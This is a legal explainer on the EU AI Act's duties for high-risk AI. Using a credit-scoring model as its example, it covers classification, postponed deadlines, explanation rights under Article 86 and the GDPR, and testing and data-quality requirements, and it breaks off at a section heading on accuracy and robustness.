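# Explainability, validation and conformity assessment for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act, and why the law leaves the methods open

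## How the AI Act regulates high-risk systems

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its provisions taking effect in stages. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, including social scoring. Some systems are subject only to disclosure duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and most are subject to no special duties. High-risk systems rank just below the banned practices, and a provider may sell one only if it meets requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and related matters.

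The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law for the general public, justifies the rules partly on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular decision or prediction. This makes it hard to tell whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone, for instance in a job application or a claim for public benefits. The Commission names credit scoring that denies people a loan as one of the high-risk uses.

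The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act before the main high-risk duties had begun to apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponing the high-risk duties and adjusting some definitions. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advised clients that the underlying obligations, such as risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment, remain unchanged.

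### Provider, deployer and affected person

Suppose a software firm trains a model to predict whether borrowers will repay and sells it under its own brand to a bank. The bank enters an applicant's income, debts and payment history, the model returns a low score, and the bank refuses the loan.

Under the Act, the firm is the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. This applies even if the system is free. The bank is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. The applicant is an affected person, a term the Act uses but does not define.

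Most of the duties fall on the firm, which chose the training data and the design. It has to make the system meet the requirements and demonstrate this before selling it. The bank has fewer duties, which include following the firm's instructions for use and assigning people to oversee the system. Under Article 86, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, someone in the applicant's position has the right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, here the bank, must provide this explanation, although the firm is the one that knows how the model works.

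A bank that builds its own model is both its provider and its deployer. A bank that buys a model and then substantially modifies it, or sells it on under its own brand, becomes the provider under Article 25, replacing the original provider for that system. Since the Omnibus, the original provider must then supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. A company is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exemption suits the maker of a general-purpose tool, but it doesn't help a firm that sells a credit scorer, because that system is high-risk from the start.

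### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6, an AI system can be classified as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the use its provider intends for it.

The product route depends on Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. The law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives the laws on lifts, toys and vehicles as examples. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system is high-risk by this route if two conditions hold. First, the system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before it goes on sale.

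The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, and it also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property. In a lift, the definition would cover software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger, but normally not software that chooses which lift to send to shorten waiting times. The European Union also excluded products that need third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as their use of the radio spectrum.

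The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk systems under the product laws in Section A of Annex I. For products under the laws in Section B, such as aircraft, the requirements apply indirectly, through changes to those laws. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Commission must now write corresponding requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

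The use route relies on Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Classification under this route depends on the intended purpose specified by the provider, which the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* makes the starting point of the analysis. Two technically identical models can therefore fall into different risk tiers if their providers specify different purposes.

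Point 5(b) of Annex III, available in the unofficial online edition artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. In May 2026 the European Commission issued its interpretation of the classification rules, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, the guidelines treat scoring models for consumer lending and mortgages as high-risk whether the lender runs its own or uses a third party's. The firm's model is therefore clearly high-risk.

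Could the firm argue its way out? Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must fit at least one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
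- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A tool that copies figures from scanned payslips into a form might meet the first of these conditions. The provider makes this judgement itself but must document it before sale and register the system in an EU database.

The exemption does not cover credit scoring systems, because under Article 6, Annex III systems that profile natural persons are always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their economic situation. A credit scoring system therefore remains high-risk even if a loan officer takes the final decision.

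### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The amended dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Union said it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that are to supervise the rules were not ready on time.

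Amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, the chapter on high-risk systems. Within those sections, it does not postpone the Commission's duty under Article 6(5) to publish guidelines on classification.

| Part of the Act | Subject | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter III, Sections 1–3, for Annex III systems | Classification, requirements, duties of providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
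| Chapter III, Sections 1–3, for Annex I products | The same | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Chapter III, Section 4 | Notified bodies (the independent assessors) and the authorities that designate them | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Chapter III, Section 5 | Standards, conformity assessment, certificates, registration | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Article 86 (Chapter IX) | Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

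The conformity assessment procedures in Article 43 and the right to an explanation in Article 86 are both outside the postponed sections. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the remaining provisions that the Omnibus had not postponed began to apply. Formally, those provisions include both articles.

Article 43 has nothing to apply to yet. It governs how the provider of a high-risk system demonstrates compliance with the requirements in Section 2, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. But those requirements are on hold, as are the rule in Section 1 that makes a system high-risk and the provider's duty in Section 3 to put its system through the assessment. A provider can run the procedure early as a rehearsal, and probably should, but no authority can require it before December 2027.

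It is harder to say when the right to an explanation in Article 86 becomes available, but the better reading seems to be 2 December 2027. The right arises when a deployer takes a decision on the basis of output from "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". On this reading, the list in Annex III takes effect only through Article 6(2), which declares those systems high-risk and does not apply until that date. A rejected applicant could argue that the right is already available because the list already exists and includes credit scoring. The European Union explained the postponement of Sections 1 to 3 in some detail in the recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the Omnibus, but did not mention Article 86 there. Until December 2027, an applicant would do better to rely on data protection law.

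Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Omnibus clarified that a system qualifies based on when the first unit of its type and model lawfully went on the market or into service. If the firm sells one copy of its scoring model in October 2027, it can keep selling the same model to other banks in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, all the duties apply, including conformity assessment.

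The scope of the exemption therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. A recital of the original Act equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", the term for changes that oblige a provider to assess a system again. Lenders refit credit models as the economy and their customers change, and it is unclear whether refitting the same kind of model on newer data alters its design. If it does, lenders will lose the exemption fairly quickly; otherwise, they could keep using older models under it for years.

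Under Article 111(2), only the Act's bans on prohibited practices apply to operators of such older systems, and the Act counts deployers as operators. On a literal reading, an applicant whom a bank turns down in 2029 because of a score from an unchanged older model therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed.

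### Fines

Under Article 99(4), the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The maximum for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7%. According to Freshfields' guide to the penalties, *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, both providers and deployers can be fined for breaching their duties, so the firm and the bank could each be fined.

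A bank with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher, so a scoring firm with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. The Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, which it calls small mid-caps.

The fines in Article 99(4) apply to breaches of the provisions it lists, which do not include Article 86, the right to an explanation. A bank that refuses to explain a decision therefore does not automatically face those fines. Each member state decides the penalty, under a general requirement that penalties be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

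### Three layers of rules

The duty of accuracy is a convenient example for examining how a firm would know it had done enough to avoid a fine, because the rules on accuracy come in three layers.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. This is an essential requirement, a legal duty that states the result a product must achieve without prescribing the technical means. The same wording applies to credit-scoring systems and to software that sorts job applications.

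Harmonised standards sit below the law. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request to support an EU law, and for the AI Act the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC. A standard on accuracy might tell a provider how to choose a measure, how to assemble test data and what to record. Following a standard is voluntary, but if a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. This is known as the presumption of conformity. Where suitable standards are missing, the Commission may adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications.

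The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that one harmonised standard was published that month. The standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The other harmonised standards were still in development.

The firm's own engineering choices are at the lowest level. If 50 of every 1,000 applicants would default, a model that approves everybody is right 95% of the time but useless to a lender, so the share of correct predictions is a poor guide. The firm might instead measure how often the model gives a defaulter a worse score than a borrower who repays. It also has to decide which years of lending to test on, whether to report results separately for different groups of applicants, and how good the results must be before it sells the model. A harmonised standard could narrow these choices.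 Without one, the firm has to make them itself and defend them to an authority if challenged.

The duties on high-risk systems are legally binding, and a company that breaches them can be fined millions of euros. However, the Act leaves the methods for meeting them open. It does not specify a technique for explaining a score, a measure of accuracy or a figure that a model has to reach.

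## What must be explained, to whom and how well

The AI Act has no general duty of explainability. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) notes that the term appears in the recitals as one component of transparency. The binding articles set separate duties towards four audiences: the authorities that supervise a system, the company that uses it, the employees who oversee it and the people it affects. In credit scoring, for example, the firm that provides the system must inform the authorities, the bank and its loan officers, and the bank must answer the rejected applicant.

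### The file for the authorities

Article 11 requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system. The file must be detailed enough for national authorities and notified bodies to assess whether the system complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, which include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of its different parameters. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the output.

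The scoring firm might write that its model estimates the probability that a borrower will miss three payments within a year, that the model was trained on past loans, and that existing debt and payment history affect the estimate most. The firm would also explain why it left out, say, the applicant's postcode. The word "parameters" is ambiguous here. In machine learning it usually means the internal numbers that a model adjusts during training, but a neural network can have thousands of these, and few mean anything alone. An authority would learn more from an account of how much each input matters, so "parameters" should probably be read as meaning inputs.

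Annex IV also requires the provider to document its decisions on trade-offs between the technical solutions it adopted to meet the requirements. If the firm chose a complex, less transparent model because it predicted defaults slightly better than a simple one, it would have to record that decision, and an authority could question it. This is only a duty to keep a record, but it is about as close as the Act comes to favouring simple models.

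If the file is not enough, market surveillance authorities can get access to a system's source code. Górski points to Article 74(13), which requires a reasoned request and allows access only when the code is necessary for the assessment and other checks have proved insufficient. The Act gives the applicant no right to see either the file or the code.

### Output that the bank can interpret

Article 13 governs what the provider tells the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. If a bank's model returns a score of 430, for example, the bank must be able to find out which event the score predicts, how likely that event is at 430, and for which kinds of applicant the estimate is unreliable, but it does not have to be able to follow the calculation.

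The same paragraph requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", with a view to compliance with the duties of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the chapter. Most of the information goes into the instructions for use, which must accompany every high-risk system. Article 13(3) lists their minimum contents, including test results, but it qualifies several of the items that bear on explanation:

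- the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, "where applicable";
- information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, "where applicable";
- the system's performance for specific persons or groups, "when appropriate";
- the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output, which the list includes among the human oversight measures without a qualifier.

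A firm could argue that its model cannot explain its scores, so it has nothing applicable to describe. This might excuse a gap in the instructions, but it would not satisfy Article 13(1), which has no such exception. A bank cannot interpret a score without being told what it means. The qualifiers make more sense as an allowance for systems whose output needs little interpretation, such as one that matches two photographs an official can compare by eye.

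### What the loan officer must understand

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on that output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

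The word "correctly" makes this requirement more demanding than Article 13. Suppose the bank's screen shows "length of credit history" as the main reason for a low score. A loan officer might take this to mean that the applicant has a poor record, when she has hardly any record. The provider should have foreseen this misreading and designed the display or the instructions to prevent it.

The Act calls the tendency to over-rely on output "automation bias" and singles out systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers, as credit scoring often does. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the provider's duty as enabling awareness of the bias. A warning on the screen and a training module might therefore be enough, since Article 14 does not expressly require the provider to show that these measures make officers rely less on the score.

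Under Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the bank must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence. Under Article 26(11), it must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Otherwise, applicants might not know there is anything to ask about.

### How the wording changed

None of these provisions names an explanation technique or requires an inherently simple model. Górski distinguishes two ways of making a model understandable. A trained person can read some models directly, such as logistic regression, which gives each input a weight in a formula. A neural network needs a separate method, commonly SHAP or LIME, to explain its output after training, which is called a post-hoc explanation. The Act permits both approaches. Its closest reference to a technique is in Article 14,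 which mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained Article 13(1) in almost its present form, except that it called deployers "users". Its list of instructions lacked the two items on explaining and interpreting output, and the proposal gave affected persons no right to an explanation. Gallese (2023), in *The AI Act proposal*, examined whether it nonetheless created a right to technical interpretability.

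In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a stricter text that would have required providers to use all available technical means, in line with the generally acknowledged state of the art, to make a system's output interpretable. Deployers would have had to know in general terms how the system worked and what data it processed, so that they could explain its decisions to affected persons. Parliament also added a right for affected persons to request an explanation covering the main parameters of the decision and the related input data.

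In the final negotiations, negotiators dropped the state-of-the-art test and restored the Commission's formula, with the two additional items in the instructions. Under Parliament's text, a firm that left out a well-established explanation method could have been in breach even if the bank using its scores understood them perfectly well. Under the final text, the firm complies with Article 13(1) if the bank can interpret the scores, however the firm achieves this. Neither text named a technique or banned any type of model.

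The final Act kept affected persons' right to an explanation, with changes. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* says that as late as February 2024, the draft gave people only a right to request an explanation, which a deployer could have refused. The final Article 86 gives them a right to obtain one. The European consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it successfully called for the right. However, the negotiators replaced Parliament's references to "main parameters" and input data with the vaguer "main elements of the decision taken".

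### The applicant's right under Article 86

An applicant is entitled to an explanation of the bank's decision only if it rests on output from an Annex III system other than those under point 2, which covers critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or affect her similarly significantly, and she must consider that it has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights.

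A refused loan should meet the test of significance. EU data protection law uses the same wording, and one of its recitals gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The condition of adverse impact is less straightforward, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains no right to credit. Parliament's 2023 text included harm to "socio-economic well-being", which would have covered a refused loan directly. Under the final wording, the applicant could instead point to the right to non-discrimination or to data protection. The test also depends partly on what the affected person considers adverse, so the bank could not easily refuse the applicant an explanation by disputing that view.

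If a loan applicant meets the conditions, the bank must give her a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the main elements of the decision and the part the system played in it. Suppose the score was acceptable but the loan officer refused the application because her employment contract was about to end. The contract would then be a main element of the decision, and an explanation of the score alone would leave it out.

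It is unclear how much the score must have influenced the decision for Article 86 to apply. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, but the corresponding recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*, refers to decisions "based mainly upon" it. If a bank gives the score a third of the weight, the decision seems to be covered under the article's wording but not the recital's. EU courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law but do not let them override the text, so the applicant has the stronger argument. The recital also helps her by stating that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which suggests that she should be able to use it to correct an error or challenge the refusal.

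Article 86 does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, makes an exception. Under Article 86(3), it also applies only "to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide the same right. For credit, two other laws provide that right at least in part.

### The older right in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to know how organisations use their personal data. For automated decision-making, Article 15(1)(h) includes a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about its significance and envisaged consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Article 22 protects people against decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception permits such a decision, for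 instance because it is necessary for a contract, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome.

A right to an explanation of an individual decision appears only in recital 71, not in the binding articles. In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, Loredan (2026) says researchers disagree most about whether the right exists. Some scholars found only a right to general information about the system, while others found a right to reasons for the particular decision.

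The word "solely" was another obstacle. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), whose analysis predates the Court's case law on the point, concluded that the rule did not apply when a bank employee refused a loan on an AI system's recommendation, unless the employee merely rubber-stamped it. A scoring agency could likewise argue that it only produced scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

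In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected a version of this argument from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency (C-634/21). After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but SCHUFA would not disclose the details. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant might have received no explanation from either company, because the lender might not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

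The ruling covers an arrangement that Article 86 might not cover. If an outside agency runs the model and sends the bank only a score, the agency seems to be the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. But the bank makes the decision, and Article 86 covers decisions made by the deployer. A court might treat the bank as a deployer too. The GDPR avoids this uncertainty by requiring the agency to explain its own score.

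The Court addressed what the explanation must contain in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court decided that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the CJEU what information the company had to provide.

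According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation.

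Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company relying on it must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a blanket rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and more work for those authorities.

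In its judgment, the CJEU asked for an explanation of how the company used the applicant's own data. This leaves little room for an approach some national courts had taken. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required a company to disclose only the aggregate weight of each factor across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. Knowing that income usually counts for half of a score does not tell an applicant why she was refused, since a missed payment might have been decisive in her case.

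### How much Article 86 adds

Legal scholars disagree about how much the right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act adds to the rights people already had. The literature on it includes a chapter by Kaminski and Malgieri (2026), in *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act*. An analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, welcomes the right but argues that its practical impact may be limited, noting that the GDPR has an equivalent right and that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The blog post *Right to explanation* argues that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment confirmed a right to explanation under the GDPR. Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so a broader GDPR right leaves less for Article 86 to add.

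*Déjà vu?*, a comparative article on the two provisions, concludes more favourably that Article 86 gives people complementary protection despite the provisions' apparent similarities. The wording supports this, since Article 86 does not require a solely automated decision and covers the decision as a whole, including the part a human played.

Other critics are less concerned with overlap than with how little the article specifies. Nnawuchi and George (2024) make this complaint in their title, *A grand entrance without a blueprint*. Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, agree that Article 86 leaves many legal questions unanswered, but they think GDPR case law can help answer them. A court deciding what counts as a "clear and meaningful" explanation will probably begin with Dun & Bradstreet.

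Górski argues that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive already provides the right to an explanation. Article 18(8) of the directive entitles a consumer to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. Guillem Izquierdo explains in *Los derechos del consumidor* that the consumer can also express a view and request a review. The right arises whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer took the final decision. Member states had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026, a year before the high-risk duties begin.

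Górski is right about most consumer loans but goes too far in excluding Article 86 altogether. The AI Act's right to an explanation gives way only to the extent that other law provides it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires an explanation of the creditworthiness assessment, but a bank may refuse a creditworthy applicant for some other reason. Article 2 of the directive also excludes loans secured by a mortgage. The separate mortgage directive requires a lender to disclose that a refusal is based on automated processing, but not to explain it. In *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, Arroyo Amayuelas (2025) likewise argues that the GDPR and the AI Act need to complement the consumer credit rules.

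Which right an applicant can use therefore depends on the loan and on how heavily the bank relied on the score:

| Refused application | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loan, bank draws strongly on the score | Applies | Applies | Covers only what the other two leave out |
| Consumer loan, score is a minor factor | Probably does not apply | Applies | Covers only what the directive leaves out |
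| Mortgage, bank draws strongly on the score | Applies | Does not apply | Covers only what the GDPR leaves out |
| Mortgage, score is a minor factor | Probably does not apply | Does not apply | Applies, unless the recital narrows it |

Article 86 matters most to the mortgage applicant whose bank treated the score as a minor factor, because she has no other right to an explanation. If courts followed the recital's phrase "based mainly upon", she would lose this right too, and Article 86 would add very little for borrowers. It would still add more outside lending, where a job applicant whom an employer rejects partly because of an automated ranking has no counterpart to the Consumer Credit Directive to rely on.

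### What a sufficient answer might contain

Suppose a bank refuses a consumer loan because the applicant scored 430 and its cut-off is 500. A letter saying that an automated system found her credit standing too low would be clear but give her almost no information. A printout of the model's formula would contain much more information, but she would not be able to understand it.

A better letter would first explain the score's role in the decision, which is that the bank refuses applications scoring below 500 unless a loan officer finds a reason to make an exception, and that the officer found none. It would list the data used and identify what lowered her score most, for example debt repayments that took up 46% of her income and two missed payments in the past year. It would add that she would have passed the cut-off if her repayments had been below 35% of her income, with everything else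 unchanged. It would also tell her how to correct the data, give her own view and request a review. She could then check whether she really missed the payments, and she would know what to change before applying again.

The statement about the 35% needs care. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a short card to such explanations that states when they hold. In its example, a model trained on German credit data rejects an applicant with no savings, and she receives an explanation advising her to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card states that this advice holds only if she doesn't open a checking account, and that changing jobs or having more or fewer dependants could alter the result. Without the card, she might save the money but also open a checking account, and be surprised by a second refusal.

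An explanation can help an applicant challenge a decision even if it does not show him how to get a different one. Górski gives the example of a bank telling an applicant that it would have approved his loan had he been 50 or younger. He cannot become younger, but he could use the information to argue that the bank discriminated against him. A bank that reports only the factors applicants can change might therefore conceal a factor that would give them grounds for a challenge.

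Górski would go further and replace technical explanation with justification. The bank would have to set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and an argument from these to the refusal, much as a judge gives reasons without describing what happened in the judge's brain. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot just say that the expert decided the case, and Górski would hold a bank that relies on a score to a similar standard.

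This would probably produce more readable letters, but a bank could write a persuasive justification that has little to do with why the model gave a low score. If the letter cites the applicant's debts when her short employment history lowered the score, she will pay off the debts and be refused again. The Court rules this out, at least under the GDPR, by requiring a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so the letter must be faithful to the model as well as intelligible to the applicant.

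The bank can write such a letter only if it knows which inputs lowered this applicant's score, and the firm controls that information. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* suggests that the bank could base its explanation on material supplied under Article 13. But the final Act does not clearly require the firm to supply enough material for this. Article 13(1) ties the degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3, whereas Article 86 is in a different chapter. Parliament's 2023 text had expressly linked the two articles. A court might restore the link by holding that a bank cannot use a score "appropriately" if it cannot explain the resulting refusals. Until one does, a bank buying a scoring model should make sure the contract requires the firm to provide reasons for each score.

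## What must be tested and to what standard

A bank can explain a credit refusal faithfully even if the score behind it was wrong. To address this, the AI Act separately requires the provider to test the system before sale, record the results and keep checking the system afterwards. For credit scoring, most of these duties apply from 2 December 2027.

### Two meanings of "validation"

Engineers often use "validation" for a step in building a model. Article 3(30), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, follows this usage and defines validation data as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning its settings, partly to prevent it from fitting the training data too closely. Suppose the scoring firm trains its model on loans from 2020 to 2023, tries twenty versions on loans from early 2024, and keeps the version that does best. The early 2024 loans are its validation data set. The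 chosen version probably does better on those loans than it would on new ones, because the firm chose it for its results on them.

To test the system fairly, the firm needs loans that were not used in training or tuning. The Act calls these testing data. Under the definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, they provide an "independent evaluation" that confirms the system's expected performance before sale.

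Validation can also mean showing with evidence that the finished system performs as needed for its intended purpose. The Act does not define this sense but relies on it. Article 13(3) requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy against which the provider "tested and validated" the system (AGORA's unofficial copy of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). A firm that gives an authority only its results on the early 2024 loans has not validated its model in this sense.

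### Identifying risks and judging what remains

The provider has to work out what could go wrong before it can decide what to test. Article 9 requires it to run a risk management process throughout the system's life (European Commission, *Article 9*). It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and add any risks discovered after sale. For example, a credit model might reject people who would have repaid, do so more often for women than for men, or approve people who then fall into debt they cannot manage.

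The provider must eliminate or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and inform deployers. The firm might remove postcodes from the model because they can reveal ethnic origin, send applicants with little credit history to a loan officer, and warn the bank about the remaining weaknesses.

Some risk will remain, and Article 9(5) requires that it "is judged to be acceptable". It does not say who judges. In practice the provider decides first, and an authority may later disagree. The Act also sets no scale or threshold, so the provider could, for example, rate each risk from 1 to 5 for probability and for severity, multiply the two, and accept anything below 8.

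Article 9(3) excludes risks that neither the system's design nor technical information could reasonably reduce. The firm does not have to prevent a recession from increasing defaults, but it should warn banks if its model becomes less reliable during one.

The Act's wording on misuse is inconsistent. Article 9(2) requires measures against the risks identified under its point (a), which covers intended use, but misuse appears in point (b). However, Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce all the risks evaluated under paragraph 2, so a provider that identified a serious misuse risk and did nothing about it would have a weak defence.

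### Metrics and thresholds set in advance

Article 9(8) requires testing "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the intended purpose. A metric is what the firm measures, such as the share of defaulters the model catches, and a threshold is the result it has to reach. The firm must set the threshold before testing, because otherwise it could find that its model catches 57% of defaulters and then set the pass mark at 55%. The firm may test at any time during development but must do so before sale.

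The Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold". The phrase could mean the probability at which a prediction counts as positive, for instance if anyone with at least a 10% chance of default is treated as a likely defaulter. It could also mean a pass mark that takes chance into account.

Suppose the firm decides that its model must catch at least 60% of defaulters, then tests it on 10,000 past loans, 500 of which ended in default. The model catches 310 of the defaulters, or 62%. Another sample of 500 defaulters would have given a slightly different result, and the usual 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. The model passes if only the measured figure counts, but fails if the firm has to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 60%. The Act does not say which rule to use, so the firm should write down its choice before running the test.

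### Data quality and bias

Test results depend on the quality of the data. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors (European Commission, *Article 10*). Recital 67 includes the labels in this requirement (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 67*). In credit scoring, the labels record whether each borrower defaulted. If one bank counts two missed payments as a default and another counts three, a firm using data from both has to reconcile their records before combining them.

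White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists "sufficiently representative" among the core concepts that the Act leaves undefined or unclear. For example, a bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but it cannot know whether the applicants it rejected would have. Its records therefore represent only the people it chose to lend to, although the model will score everyone who applies. Lenders can estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, but only by making assumptions. Article 10 requires the firm to formulate its assumptions and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, but does not specify how large a gap is tolerable.

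The data must also reflect the setting where the system will be used, to the extent the intended purpose requires. A firm that trained its model on German loans would need evidence that the model works for Portuguese borrowers before selling it to a bank in Portugal.

Article 10(2) requires the provider to examine the data for biases that could harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. It does not list the groups to compare or set a maximum difference between them. The firm can usually compare men with women, or younger with older borrowers, under ordinary data protection rules. Bias related to ethnic origin or health is harder to check because the GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing these "special categories" of personal data.

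Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union added it in 2026 to replace and widen an exception in Article 10(5). The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. The exception already applies, so that providers can prepare before the Article 10 duties begin.

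Article 4a now covers deployers too, which may be useful in lending. If a bank lawfully holds sensitive data about its customers but cannot pass them to the firm, it could run the comparison itself and report the totals. The article does not require deployers to do this.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

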